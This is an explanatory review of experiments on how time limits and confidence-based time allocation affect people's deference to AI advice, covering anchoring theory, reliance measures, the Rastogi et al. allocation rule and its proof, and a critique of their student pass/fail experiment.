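# Time Limits, Confidence-Based Response Time and Deference to AI Advice

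## What these experiments vary and what they measure

In AI-assisted decision-making, a computer model recommends an answer and a person makes the final decision. Banks use this arrangement to assess credit risk, and some doctors use it to read scans. The models make mistakes, so many studies measure how often people follow the recommendation and whether they reject it when it is wrong. In some of these studies, experimenters fix, shorten, randomise or adapt the number of seconds a person has for each decision, then count how often the person's final answer matches the AI's.

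In *Deciding Fast and Slow* (preprint 2020, journal version 2022), Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues asked online workers to predict whether a student would pass or fail a class. In one trial, the worker sees an AI's prediction, such as "fail", next to ten facts about the student: each parent's education and job, weekly hours of study, hours out with friends, absences, past failures, any extra educational support, and interest in higher education. The AI is a logistic regression, a simple statistical model that turns a weighted sum of such facts into a probability. The trial lasts 25 seconds, and the worker picks "pass" or "fail" at some point during that time.

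The 25 seconds are the *time window*. A worker who picks "fail" shows *deference*, which means giving the AI's answer as one's final answer, whether or not it is right. The model's probability is also its *AI confidence*, its estimate of the probability that its answer is right. Suppose its confidence for this student is 0.62. The model has good *calibration* if 62% of the predictions it makes with that confidence are correct.

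In their second experiment, Rastogi and colleagues gave workers 25 seconds when the AI's confidence was below 0.75 and 10 seconds when it was 0.75 or more, a rule known as *confidence-based time*. One group also saw the word "low" or "high" with each prediction. The researchers call this word an "explanation" because it accounts for the time limit. *Confidence label* is a plainer name, since the word gives no reason for the prediction itself.

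A long time limit is of little use to a person without *complementary knowledge*, meaning information that they have and the AI lacks. Such knowledge lets them catch some of the AI's errors. Rastogi and colleagues created it artificially in their second experiment by training the AI on seven of the ten facts about each student and withholding study hours, hours out with friends and extra support. A worker who sees that a student studies far more than most then has a reason to overrule a "fail" prediction, based on information the model lacked.

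### Five things "time" can mean

In the student task, the next record appears only after the time window ends, so workers can't finish the job sooner by answering quickly. This gives them time to think but cannot ensure that they use all of it.

A deadline, by contrast, cuts off late answers but lets participants finish early, which those paid a flat fee have an incentive to do. It also produces missing answers, which the experimenter can drop or count as errors. If the AI's answer is submitted by default when time runs out, that rule itself raises measured deference.

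Some experimenters might show a clock without enforcing a time limit. Such a clock can affect people only by making them feel hurried, and may hardly change how long they take. Others might limit how long people can see the material, for example by removing a picture after a second or two, and then let them think for as long as they like. This shortens the time for gathering evidence but not the time for deliberation. It may also leave the AI's answer as the only thing to look at.

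The last kind is a delay before the advice appears, which gives the person time to consider the material without it. Park and colleagues used such a delay in 2019. Rastogi and colleagues distinguish their work from that study because their workers had the AI's prediction from the start.

*Time pressure* refers only to a window, deadline or visible clock that leaves people less time than they would otherwise take. A 10-second window creates pressure if the task needs 15 seconds, but not if it needs five. Rastogi and colleagues ran a short pilot to find how much time their task needed, and settled on a range from 10 seconds, which was necessary, to 25 seconds, which was sufficient. Their 25-second window is better described as ample time than as pressure, and comparing it with the 10-second window does not show what would happen at three seconds.

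If the experimenter assigns the time windows at random, long and short trials differ, on average, only in length. Under confidence-based time, the long windows go to the predictions with the lowest AI confidence, so a plain comparison of long with short trials would mix the effect of time with how hard the student is to predict.

### Which answer comes first

*Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) described three mental shortcuts that people use when they are unsure. One is adjustment from an anchor, in which people predicting a number start from a relevant value available to them and move away from it, usually not far enough. The shortcut takes little effort and mostly works, but it leads to errors in a predictable direction. *Anchoring* is the pull of that first answer, whether people saw it or formed it themselves. Later accounts attribute the insufficient adjustment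 to effort, since people tend to stop once they reach a plausible answer, and this is why extra time looks like a remedy. A pass-or-fail question has only two possible answers, so adjusting means switching to the other one.

The order of events affects what a person anchors on. With *advice first*, the person sees the AI's answer before giving their own, so the AI's answer is the obvious anchor. With *own answer first*, the person answers alone, then sees the AI's answer and may revise. Their first guess is then a rival anchor, and reluctance to leave it makes deference less likely. If more time helps people move away from an anchor, it could lower deference with advice first and raise it with own answer first, so results from the two orders should not be averaged together.

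Researchers disagree about whether participants should see the AI's advice first or give their own answer first. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, studied advice first, partly because of this anchoring on one's own guess and partly because many real decisions involve no separate human judgment before the AI's output arrives. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, insist that participants answer first. Otherwise, they argue, nobody can tell whether a person who agrees with a correct AI has judged its advice well or simply had the same idea. Both arguments seem sound, so the choice is between realism and a clearer measure of the advice's effect.

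Participants now usually give their own answer before they see the AI's advice. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found this order in 20 of them. Four showed the advice first, including two that used both orders. They searched for studies that measure appropriate reliance, and several such measures require a first answer, so the count probably overstates how common this order is in the field at large.

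Asking participants for their own answer first also complicates any time limit, which can apply to the first answer, the revision or both. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) separated the two answers by two weeks, long enough that participants should have remembered little of their first estimates. In the study, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images without help, then repeated the task with an AI's estimates. Each time, they worked under time limits on half the images.

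### Ten invented trials

The example below illustrates the common measures. Three imaginary people judge the same ten students. They give identical first answers on their own, then see the AI's answer, and differ only in what they do next. The AI is right about students 1 to 7 and wrong about 8 to 10.

| Student | Outcome | AI's answer | First answer (all three) | Ana's final answer | Ben's final answer | Cara's final answer |
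|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| 2 | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| 3 | fail | fail | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| 4 | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| 5 | fail | fail | pass | fail | fail | fail |
| 6 | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass | fail |
| 7 | fail | fail | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| 8 | fail | pass | fail | fail | fail | pass |
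| 9 | pass | fail | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| 10 | pass | fail | fail | fail | fail | fail |

| Measure | Trials it uses | Ana | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 1–10 | 6/10 | 8/10 | 8/10 |
| Accuracy | 1–10 | 7/10 | 9/10 | 5/10 |
| Overreliance | 8–10 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 3/3 |
| Relative AI reliance | 5–7 | 1/3 | 3/3 | 1/3 |
| Relative self-reliance | 8–9 | 2/2 | 2/2 | 0/2 |
| Mean weight of advice | 5–9 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

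The *agreement rate* is the share of trials on which the final answer matches the AI's. *Accuracy* is the share of final answers that are correct. Ben and Cara each agree with the AI eight times, and Ana agrees six times. Ben answers correctly for two more students than Ana does, and Cara for two fewer.

Ben and Cara are the two extremes. Schoeffer and colleagues worked out the range of accuracy that any agreement rate permits. In a yes-or-no task, someone who agrees with the AI on eight answers in ten disagrees on two. If both disagreements fall on the AI's errors, the person gets nine right, compared with the AI's seven. If both fall on its correct answers, the person gets five right. At an agreement rate of seven in ten, the range is wider, from 40% to 100%.

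Schoeffer and colleagues give the expected accuracy of someone who cannot tell the AI's good answers from its bad ones as *A* × *p* + (1 − *A*) × (1 − *p*), where *A* is the agreement rate and *p* is the AI's accuracy. If *p* is 70%, each ten-point drop in agreement lowers that person's accuracy by four points. A longer time limit that only made people disagree more often would therefore lower their accuracy. To raise it, the extra time has to make them disagree on trials where the AI is wrong.

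*Overreliance* is the share of the AI's wrong answers that the person accepts, which is one of three for Ana and Ben and all three for Cara. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) gives a recent example of the same split, for advice from an AI that combines several kinds of input. Explanations in ordinary language raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the AI was wrong, people overrode it about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without (40.0%), so the gain doesn't show that they got better at spotting errors. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) scores reliance by the payoff it brings instead of by acceptance rates.

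"Overreliance" has several meanings. Schemmer and colleagues apply it only when a person was right at first and then switched to a wrong answer, which excludes student 10, where everyone was wrong from the start. Raees and Papangelis divide those harmful switches by all the trials on which the person and the AI initially disagreed. Cara scores 3/3 on the table's definition, 2/2 on Schemmer and colleagues' and 2/5 on Raees and Papangelis's. Schoeffer and colleagues count a person as over-relying whenever they agree with the AI more often than the AI is right, which would include Ben, the best of the three.

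The two "relative" measures come from Schemmer and colleagues, who use only trials on which the person's first answer differs from the AI's. *Relative AI reliance* is the share of trials on which the person switched to the AI's answer, out of those where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right. *Relative self-reliance* is the share on which the person kept their first answer, out of those where they were right and the AI was wrong. Someone who always judged the advice correctly would score 1 on both measures, while someone who always followed the AI would score 1 on the first and 0 on the second.

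Their own experiment shows why two measures are better than one. About 200 people sorted hotel reviews into genuine and fake with help from a simple text classifier. The classifier was 86% accurate overall, but the researchers chose the 16 reviews so that it was wrong on half. When it highlighted the words behind its prediction, relative AI reliance rose from 30% to 39%, a difference on the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.05). Relative self-reliance barely changed, from 72% to 69%, so people followed more of the correct advice without clearly following more of the incorrect advice.

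Numerical estimates call for another measure, the *weight of advice*. With *I* for the initial estimate, *A* now for the advice and *F* for the final estimate, it is

(*F* − *I*) / (*A* − *I*).

A pathologist who first says 40% tumour cells, sees the AI's 60% and settles on 50% has a weight of (50 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 0.5. Zero means that the advice changed nothing and 1 that the person adopted it whole. As Rosbach and colleagues point out, the value can drop below 0 when people move away from the advice or pass 1 when they overshoot it, and it does not exist when the first estimate equals the advice. Researchers often clip stray values to the 0–1 range, which can hide strong reactions. For a sense of scale, people in advice experiments move about 30% of the way on average, while a weight near 0.5 would usually be sensible for honest advice that is independent of one's own estimate. (Readers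 who look the formula up in Raees and Papangelis will find the fraction upside down.)

On a pass-or-fail trial the weight can only be 0 or 1, so its mean is the share of disagreements in which the person switched. Ben and Cara both score 0.6. Like the agreement rate, the weight measures how far people moved but not whether they should have.

The last three rows of the second table require people's first answers, which experiments that show the advice first, such as the student task, do not collect. Rastogi and colleagues use the agreement rate as their measure of anchoring, provided the trials give people some reason to answer differently from the AI. This condition is needed because people agree with a model for many reasons, including having reached the same conclusion themselves. Their second experiment has a partial substitute for the missing first answers, a group that worked without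 the AI. That group's answers matched 62.3% of the AI's predictions.

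## Why more time should weaken an AI's pull, and when that helps

Many Americans estimate the boiling point of water on Mount Everest by starting from the familiar 100°C and lowering it, because the air is thinner there. Such adjustments usually stop too soon. According to *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic* (Epley and Gilovich, 2006), this happens because people adjust in small steps and stop at the first value that seems plausible. The plausible values form a range around the correct one, so a person coming down from 100°C stops near the top of that range. People get closer to the correct value only if they are able and willing to search further.

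Anything that makes the search harder should therefore leave people nearer the anchor. In one of Epley and Gilovich's experiments, people who had to hold eight letters in memory covered 72.2% of the distance from the anchor to the correct answer, while people with nothing to memorise covered 101.4%. Too little time could have the same effect on a worker who reads an AI's "fail" before looking at the student's record.

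### Stopping early as a sensible trade

Thinking takes time, so stopping early can be rational. Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2017), in *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, turned this idea into a model. A person makes a series of small adjustments, and the best number of adjustments, *t*, is the one that minimises

expected cost of error after *t* adjustments + *c* × *t*,

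where *c* is the cost of the time that one adjustment takes. Each adjustment removes about the same fraction of whatever bias remains. If *a* is the anchor, *x* the correct value and *r* the share of the bias that survives one adjustment, the average bias left after *t* adjustments is about

(*a* − *x*) × *r*^*t*.

Suppose the anchor is 100°C, the correct value is 70°C and *r* is 0.8. The bias starts at 30 degrees. Five adjustments reduce it to 9.8 degrees and another five reduce it to 3.2, so the first five remove about three times as much bias as the next five. If the person weighs the time for each adjustment as heavily as one degree of error, the ninth adjustment is just worth making and the tenth is not, so they stop with 4 degrees of bias left. If they weigh time twice as heavily, they stop after five adjustments, with 9.8 degrees left.

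In the student task, answering early does not bring the next record any sooner, so the only drawback of using more of the window is the mental effort. Under this model, people should keep adjusting until the window closes or the effort stops being worthwhile. A longer window should therefore leave them less attached to the AI's answer, with most of the benefit coming in the early seconds.

The same psychologists tested the model's main prediction in *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment* (2018). Online participants predicted when a traveller would board a bus, given the timetable and some past departures. They had no deadline, but in half the conditions they lost 30 of the 100 points on offer for each second they took. When people produced their own starting guess, they adjusted 50.7% of the way to the correct answer without this penalty and 31.0% with it. In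 a second experiment, the anchor came from a question about whether the traveller would depart before or after a given time, and the penalty cut adjustment from 37.2% to 28.2%.

The second experiment is the closer parallel to AI advice because its anchors also came from outside. Psychologists have disagreed about whether people adjust from such anchors. Epley and Gilovich (2004), in *Are adjustments insufficient?*, concluded that people adjust from values they produce themselves and know to be wrong, but not from uncertain values that someone else supplies. Simmons, LeBoeuf and Nelson (2010), in *The Effect of Accuracy Motivation on Anchoring and Adjustment*, replied that people adjust from supplied values too, but that the adjustment is hard to detect when they are unsure which way to move. This difficulty should not arise in the student task, because a worker who doubts a "fail" has only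 one way to move.

The evidence behind the theory has weakened since Rastogi and colleagues built on it in 2020. *Need for Cognition, Cognitive Load, and Forewarning do not Moderate Anchoring Effects* (Röseler, Bögler and colleagues, 2024) reports three replications of Epley and Gilovich's work with 657 people. Anchors reliably pulled estimates, but neither a memory load nor a warning about the pull had a detectable effect on it. FORRT's replication atlas lists one other attempt, from 2021, which also found no effect of a warning.

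Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025) made a more direct challenge in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*. They found no effect of time on anchoring in any of their four preregistered studies, which included 898 people in total. In the first, from late 2021, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after seeing a hint of either half or double the true length. Half of them had about two minutes for the whole questionnaire, and the rest had no time limit. Estimates were about 1,570 km longer after high hints than after low ones, but this difference was not significantly larger in the hurried group.

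These results count against a general law that more time means less anchoring, though they apply only imperfectly to AI advice. The hurried group answered in less than half the time of the others (a median of 124 seconds against 266) but reported feeling barely more pressure. None of the four studies paid participants for accuracy. One used a choice between two answers, as the student task does, but its anchor had no effect to begin with, so the study couldn't show time weakening it. Röseler and colleagues also doubt that the bus task measures anchoring in the usual sense, since it differs so much from the standard experiments.

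Longer windows could still reduce deference simply because they give people more time to read. A worker may not read as far as the student's study hours in 10 seconds, but probably will in 25.

### How strongly the AI's answer counts

Rastogi and colleagues describe the AI's pull with a modified version of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence. Let *y* be a possible answer, *D* the facts about the student, and *M* the AI's output. The strength of a person's belief in *y* is proportional to

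P(*D* | *y*)^α × P(*M* | *y*)^β × P(*y*)^γ.

For each answer *y*, the person multiplies how likely they think these facts would be if *y* were right, how likely the AI's output would be in that case, and how plausible *y* seemed beforehand. They pick the answer with the higher product.

With all three exponents at 1, the model describes ordinary Bayesian reasoning by someone who treats the facts and the AI's output as separate pieces of evidence. An ideal reasoner would not do that in the student task, because the AI computes its prediction from facts that the worker also sees, so those facts would count twice. Other values of the exponents represent biases. β is above 1 when people anchor on the AI, and γ is above 1 when they show confirmation bias, the tendency to stick with what they already believed. A change in α represents selective use of the facts. A negative β can represent people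 who take weak evidence for an answer as a reason to choose the opposite one.

Suppose a worker starts with no opinion about a student, and the facts favour "pass" by 3 to 1. The AI predicts "fail". If the worker thinks the AI is right 70% of the time, its prediction favours "fail" by 70 to 30, or 2.33 to 1. With β = 1, the odds of "pass" are 3 / 2.33, or about 1.3 to 1, so the worker overrules the AI. With β = 1.5, the AI's factor rises to 2.33^1.5, or about 3.6, so the odds of "pass" fall below even and the worker defers. The worker switches from overruling the AI to deferring when β reaches about 1.3.

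Rastogi and colleagues use the agreement rate to measure anchoring because, with everything else fixed, more decisions match the AI's answer as β rises. At very high values of β, the person always agrees. At β = 1, agreement is at a baseline that depends on the task.

The condition that "everything else stays fixed" is important because agreement can change even when β does not. If the same worker believes that the AI is right 85% of the time, its "fail" counts for 5.7 to 1 and outweighs the facts even with β = 1. The worker then agrees because of a high opinion of the AI, not bias, and 85% is the figure that Rastogi and colleagues gave their workers. Randomly assigning time windows deals with this problem, but it cannot separate a weaker anchor from better reading. If extra seconds reveal facts that strengthen the case for "pass" from 3 to 1 to 8 to 1, agreement falls while β stays the same.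 The formula also contains no term for time, so the claim that β shrinks as seconds pass depends on the psychology of adjustment.

For someone who only wants better decisions, the cause of the fall in agreement matters less than where it happens.

### When extra disagreement pays

On a question with two possible answers, a person ends up right in one of two ways, by agreeing with the AI when it is right or by disagreeing when it is wrong. Accuracy is therefore

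P(agree | AI right) × P(AI right) + P(disagree | AI wrong) × P(AI wrong).

Rastogi and colleagues give this formula correctly, with the second probability written as 1 − P(agree | AI wrong), but they omit the "1 −" when they restate it with time included. The misprinted version counts agreement with a wrong answer as a success. Its two terms add up to the overall agreement rate, so maximising it would mean always deferring to the AI. The error doesn't affect the later argument, because the proof never uses that line and the appendix has the correct form.

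Let *p* be the share of the AI's answers that are right. Suppose extra time lowers agreement by *d*R percentage points when the AI is right and by *d*W points when it is wrong. Accuracy then changes by

(1 − *p*) × *d*W − *p* × *d*R.

The first term is the errors caught, and the second is the right answers abandoned. Extra time helps only if the first is larger, so *d*W must be more than *p* / (1 − *p*) times *d*R. In other words, more than half of the new disagreements must be with wrong answers.

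The required ratio is 60/40, or 1.5, for an AI that is right 60% of the time, and 92.3/7.7, or about 12, for one that is right 92.3% of the time. In the second case, agreement on wrong answers must fall about 12 points for each point it falls on right ones, because the AI gives about 12 times as many right answers as wrong ones. The table shows the calculation for 1,000 predictions and a five-point fall in agreement on the AI's right answers.

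| AI accuracy | Right answers | Wrong answers | Right answers abandoned | Fall in agreement on wrong answers needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 600 | 400 | 30 | 7.5 points |
| 80% | 800 | 200 | 40 | 20 points |
| 92.3% | 923 | 77 | 46 | 60 points |

A 60-point drop is large and sometimes impossible. If people already reject half of the AI's wrong answers, agreement with those answers can fall by at most another 50 points, so extra time cannot make up for the loss. With a very accurate AI, a longer window can therefore sharply reduce overreliance and still lower overall accuracy.

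In the second experiment by Rastogi and colleagues, people working alone were only slightly more accurate than someone who always deferred to the AI would have been, even though the AI was weak. The AI was right on 60% of the test questions, and people working without it were right on 61.9%. The reported figures imply that these people matched about 70% of the AI's right answers and contradicted about half of its wrong ones. Compared with someone who always defers, they therefore agreed with the AI about 30 points less often when it was right and 50 points less often when it was wrong. The ratio of those two drops is about 1.7, just above the 1.5 needed for independence to improve accuracy, and the gain is about two points.

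People could gain much more by choosing when to rely on their own judgment. If the same people had accepted every right AI answer and used their own judgment only on the wrong ones, they would have scored about 80%. Nobody can do this perfectly, since it requires knowing in advance which answers are wrong, but the AI's confidence is a rough guide.

### The allocation rule and its proof

Giving every decision plenty of time is often impossible. Rastogi and colleagues use the example of a company whose software flags so many suspicious invoices that its fraud experts cannot study each one at length. They ask how an organiser should divide a total time *T* among a person's *N* decisions to maximise the share of final answers that are right.

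The organiser sees only whether the AI's confidence in each answer is low or high. Write *L*(*t*) for the expected accuracy of the person's final answers on low-confidence trials with *t* seconds each, and *H*(*t*) for the same on high-confidence trials. The whole argument rests on what Rastogi and colleagues call Assumption 1:

- *L*(*t*) never falls as *t* increases.
- *H*(*t*) never rises as *t* increases.

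The second half is more surprising because it implies that thinking longer about a high-confidence answer never helps on average. At zero seconds, a person can only accept the AI's answer, so their accuracy equals the AI's. As time passes, people rely more on their own judgment. If they are better than the AI when its confidence is low and worse when its confidence is high, more time should raise accuracy on low-confidence trials and lower it on high-confidence ones.

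Rastogi and colleagues offer a second, less convincing justification. They argue that more time lowers agreement with both right and wrong answers, and that on low-confidence trials the AI is wrong so often that the errors people catch outweigh the right answers they reject. Their first experiment did find more disagreement in longer windows on answers they had deliberately made wrong. But a well-calibrated AI that chooses between two answers always has a confidence of at least 50%, since otherwise it would choose the other one. Even its least confident answers are right at least as often as they are wrong, so the break-even ratio never drops below 1. Disagreeing does less harm when the AI's confidence is low, but people still need some ability to tell its errors from its right answers.

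Given Assumption 1, the best rule is easy to find. Proposition 1 gives every high-confidence trial the shortest allowed window, *t*min, and shares the remaining time equally among the low-confidence trials. If *q* is the share of low-confidence trials, their window *t*max satisfies

*q* × *t*max + (1 − *q*) × *t*min = *T* / *N*.

Low-confidence trials get 25 seconds, as in the second experiment, when half the trials are in each group, the average time is 17.5 seconds and the minimum is 10.

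The proof starts with any schedule that has one window for low-confidence trials and another for high-confidence trials. Shortening the high-confidence window to the minimum does not reduce accuracy on those trials, by the second half of the assumption. Giving the time saved to the low-confidence trials does not reduce accuracy there either, by the first half. Therefore, no schedule of this kind can do better than the rule.

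A corollary compares the rule with two simpler schedules that use the same total time. One gives every trial 17.5 seconds. Its expected accuracy is *q* × *L*(17.5) + (1 − *q*) × *H*(17.5), while the rule's is *q* × *L*(25) + (1 − *q*) × *H*(10). The rule does at least as well on both kinds of trial because *L*(25) is at least *L*(17.5) and *H*(10) is at least *H*(17.5).

The other schedule assigns the same 25-second and 10-second windows at random, so some low-confidence trials get only 10 seconds and some high-confidence trials get 25. Giving those low-confidence trials 25 seconds and those high-confidence trials 10 turns the random schedule into the confidence-based one, and under Assumption 1 neither change lowers accuracy. Both comparisons show only that the confidence-based rule is no worse. If time made no difference, Assumption 1 would still hold and all three schedules would be equally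 accurate.

### Whether the rule beats every schedule

Proposition 1 covers schedules in which all low-confidence trials get the same window. A freer schedule could give one of them 40 seconds and another 10. Part of the proof still holds, because moving time from high-confidence trials to low-confidence ones never lowers accuracy, however unevenly the organiser spreads it. Assumption 1 does not determine how to divide the time among the low-confidence trials.

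Suppose two low-confidence trials share 50 seconds, and people need 40 seconds to read a record and reach their own judgment. They are right 50% of the time with less than 40 seconds and 70% of the time with 40 seconds or more. Accuracy never falls as time increases, so the assumption holds. Equal windows of 25 seconds give 50% accuracy on both trials. Windows of 40 and 10 seconds give 70% on one and 50% on the other, so the uneven schedule has a higher average accuracy, at 60%.

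Equal sharing is sure to be best only if returns diminish, so that each extra second adds no more accuracy than the one before. Then moving a second from a trial with more time to a trial with less never loses more accuracy than it gains, and repeating the move leads to equal windows. Lieder and colleagues find diminishing returns in their model, but for the bias in a numerical estimate, which shrinks a little with every adjustment. A pass-or-fail answer changes all at once. In the earlier example, if β started at 2 and declined over time, the worker would keep answering "fail" until β reached 1.3, so the seconds before that point would add no accuracy. Across many students and workers the answers would flip at different times, and whether the resulting curve shows diminishing returns would have to be tested with data. Rastogi and colleagues' claim for their rule is correct for schedules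 with one window per confidence level, but extending it to all other schedules requires diminishing returns.

### How safe the assumptions are

The rule depends on AI confidence separating more reliable answers from less reliable ones. In the second experiment by Rastogi and colleagues it did, but not very precisely. The AI was right on 70% of the 20 high-confidence predictions and, given its overall accuracy of 60%, on half of the 20 low-confidence ones. A well-calibrated model would be right on at least 75% of predictions with a stated confidence of 0.75 or more, so this one was probably overconfident, although chance could explain some of the gap in such a small set. If the sorting were perfect and the person were worse than the AI on every high-confidence case, the best minimum time would be zero, and the person would simply accept those answers. Rastogi and colleagues advise a minimum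 above zero so that somebody still looks at the answers about which the AI may be wrongly confident.

The rule also requires people's complementary knowledge to be more useful where the AI's confidence is low. This was true here: people working without the AI were right on 61.8% of its low-confidence errors but only 29.8% of its high-confidence errors. The pattern may not hold in other settings. For example, a student's parents, absences and past results may all point to a pass, but the student never studies and goes out every night. An AI that lacks those last two facts may be very confident about this student. A person who knows them could correct the AI, but the rule gives that person the least time to do so.

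The proof also treats *L* and *H* as fixed curves, so 10 seconds on a high-confidence trial produces the same accuracy under every schedule. That assumption fails if people infer something about the AI from how much time they get. Confidence-based time gives people the most time to notice faults in the answers that are most often wrong. Some may work out that a short window means a reliable answer and defer more on short trials, which would help. Others may conclude that the AI is worse than it is and distrust it on every trial. Rastogi and colleagues suspected the second reaction when workers who had the rule but no confidence label agreed with high-confidence predictions less often than expected. If people distrust the AI in this way, *H*(10) is lower under confidence-based time than under random time, and the rule can do worse than a random schedule even if both halves of Assumption 1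 hold within each group.

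## An experiment with four fixed time windows

The allocation rule is based on the assumption that people move further away from an AI's answer when they have more time. Rastogi and colleagues tested that assumption before they tested the rule, in an experiment first published in October 2020. They predicted that people who knew enough to give a different answer would be more likely to reject the AI's answer if they had a longer time window.

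The researchers recruited 47 workers in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The session took 27 minutes on average and paid $3.50, plus a $1 bonus to encourage accuracy. Workers did the student task described earlier. The researchers had trained the AI on 70% of a set of 1,044 student records and kept the rest for testing. Workers had no information that the AI lacked, unlike in the later experiment.

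### Practice and a misleading accuracy figure

All workers first practiced on the same 15 students. They gave an answer for each student, then saw the true outcome and the AI's prediction. Bar charts showed how often students with each characteristic had passed, but the researchers removed the charts for the test.

At the start of the practice, the researchers told workers that the AI was 85% accurate. Its actual accuracy was 70.8% on the records it had learned from and 66.5% on the rest. They chose the practice students so that the AI's performance would match the claim (the closest possible score is 13 out of 15, or 87%). They wanted workers to anchor on the AI after only a short training. They defend the mismatch as realistic because a model that did well on old cases can do worse when the cases change.

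In the 36 test trials, the AI answers shown on screen were right 21 times (58.3%). The researchers had deliberately reversed eight correct answers. Without that change, the AI would have been right about 29 of the 36 students (81%).

### Eight reversed answers

The researchers needed errors that a careful worker could catch. A model's real errors are often unsuitable because they tend to involve students with misleading records, such as a student with a good history who failed anyway. Reading such a record more carefully makes the wrong answer seem more plausible.

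Rastogi and colleagues therefore picked eight students for whom the AI was right with a confidence between 0.6 and 0.8, and showed workers the opposite of its answer. In these *probe trials*, the facts on screen still pointed to the correct answer, so a worker who had learned the patterns had a reason to overrule the AI. The researchers used only a few such trials because they feared that more errors would make workers stop trusting the AI altogether.

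Reversing the answers solves one problem but makes the errors unusual. The answer displayed on a probe trial contradicts the model's calculation, which never happens when a logistic regression is working properly. The results may therefore apply better to a software fault or tampered output than to a model's own mistakes.

The test had four blocks of nine students, and each block had two probe trials and seven unmodified ones. Every worker had windows of 10, 15, 20 and 25 seconds, one length per block, in random order. Workers may tire or come to distrust the AI as the test goes on, and the random order spreads such changes across all four windows.

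### Results on the probe trials

Workers disagreed with the AI on 48% of probe trials at 10 seconds and on 67% at 25 seconds. The AI was wrong on all of these trials, so agreeing with it was overreliance, which fell from 52% to 33%. On the unmodified trials, disagreement stayed near 10% in every window. Workers were therefore not just guessing, which would have produced about 50% disagreement on both kinds of trial.

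These percentages are based on only 94 answers per window, from two probe trials for each of the 47 workers. The rise from 48% to 67% amounts to about 18 more correct answers.

The researchers also fitted a straight line to disagreement across the four windows. Its slope was 0.01 per second, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.001 to 0.018. They estimated the interval by bootstrapping, which meant drawing 5,000 new samples from the data and refitting the line to each. Over the 15 seconds between the shortest and longest windows, a slope of 0.01 gives a rise of 15 percentage points, compared with 19 in the raw data.

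Rounding could explain the whole gap. A steady climb from 48% to 67% has a slope of 0.0127, which also rounds to 0.01. The middle windows could contribute too, since the raw rise ignores them and the line does not. With the same number of answers in each window, the slope of an ordinary fitted line is

0.0114 + 0.02 × *d*,

where *d* is the change in the disagreement rate from the 15-second window to the 20-second one. For the slope to be exactly 0.01, disagreement would have to fall by seven points between those two windows. The midpoint of the confidence interval is 0.0095, which hints at a dip of roughly that size, although bootstrap intervals need not be symmetrical.

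The interval corresponds to a rise of between 1.5 and 27 points. The experiment therefore gives some evidence that more time increased disagreement with wrong answers, but leaves the size of the increase very uncertain. Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, points out that this is the only statistical test reported for the pattern and that it barely reaches significance. The researchers did not register their analysis in advance or publish their data, so nobody can check whether other reasonable analyses give the same result.

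The design adds some noise. All workers saw the students in the same order, so each block had its own pair of probe students, the same for every worker. If the first pair happened to be easy and more workers had their 25-second window in that block than in the others, the long window would look better than it was. Randomizing the order of the windows makes a large imbalance unlikely but, with 47 workers and four windows, cannot rule it out.

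Habits may also carry over from one window to the next. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) had 159 people solve logic puzzles in four blocks, alternately with and without visible timers. People who began without timers worked faster in their second untimed block, which followed a timed one, than in their first. If the same happened with students' records, workers who learned to skim in a 10-second block would have kept skimming at 25 seconds, and the experiment would understate the effect of time.

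### Whether the workers deferred too much

Collins objects to calling this behaviour anchoring bias. The researchers told workers that the AI was right 85% of the time and arranged the practice to confirm it, so he thinks it was reasonable for them to follow its advice.

The weighted version of Bayes' rule supports him. As in the earlier example, the answer of an AI that is right 85% of the time counts for 5.7 to 1. On the probe trials, the model's confidence in the true answer was between 0.6 and 0.8, which gives odds of between 1.5 to 1 and 4 to 1 in favour of that answer. A worker who drew the same confidence from the records, believed the 85% figure and gave it its full weight (β = 1) would defer on all eight probe trials. The real workers overruled the AI on nearly half of them even at 10 seconds. They may have doubted the figure, given it too little weight, or found the facts more decisive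 than the model's confidence implies.

If the same worker instead knows that only 58.3% of the displayed answers are right, the odds in favor of the AI's answer are just 1.4 to 1, and the worker should overrule it on every probe trial. The real workers therefore deferred too much given the AI's actual performance, but too little given what they had been told.

The experiment cannot show how much the 85% claim contributed, because all 47 workers heard it. People do follow AI advice without any such claim. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, asked 377 people to judge from photographs whether someone was over 21, before and after seeing an AI's recommendation. ("DGP" stands for data-generating process, here the source of the advice.) About half the participants received details of the AI's accuracy, and the rest received none. Both groups changed their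 judgments little when the AI confirmed a strong opinion and much more when it contradicted one. The accuracy figures were true, so the study does not show the effect of an inflated figure.

Collins also suspects an error in the 10% disagreement rate on unmodified trials, which he finds unbelievably low. The rate is low but possible, because the facts on these trials usually supported the AI's answer, so workers had little reason to disagree. Rastogi and colleagues interpret the rate as a sign that workers knew no more than the AI, as one would expect when both had the same facts.

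The improvement from longer windows came entirely from answers that the researchers had reversed. On the AI's unaltered output, which included seven errors, an extra 15 seconds per student made no visible difference to how often workers disagreed with the AI. The researchers do not report results for those seven errors separately, so the average could hide an improvement on them.

### Better reading or a weaker anchor

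The main difficulty, raised in the previous section, is that a longer window also gives workers time to read more of the record. They may then reject a wrong answer even if the AI influences them as strongly as before.

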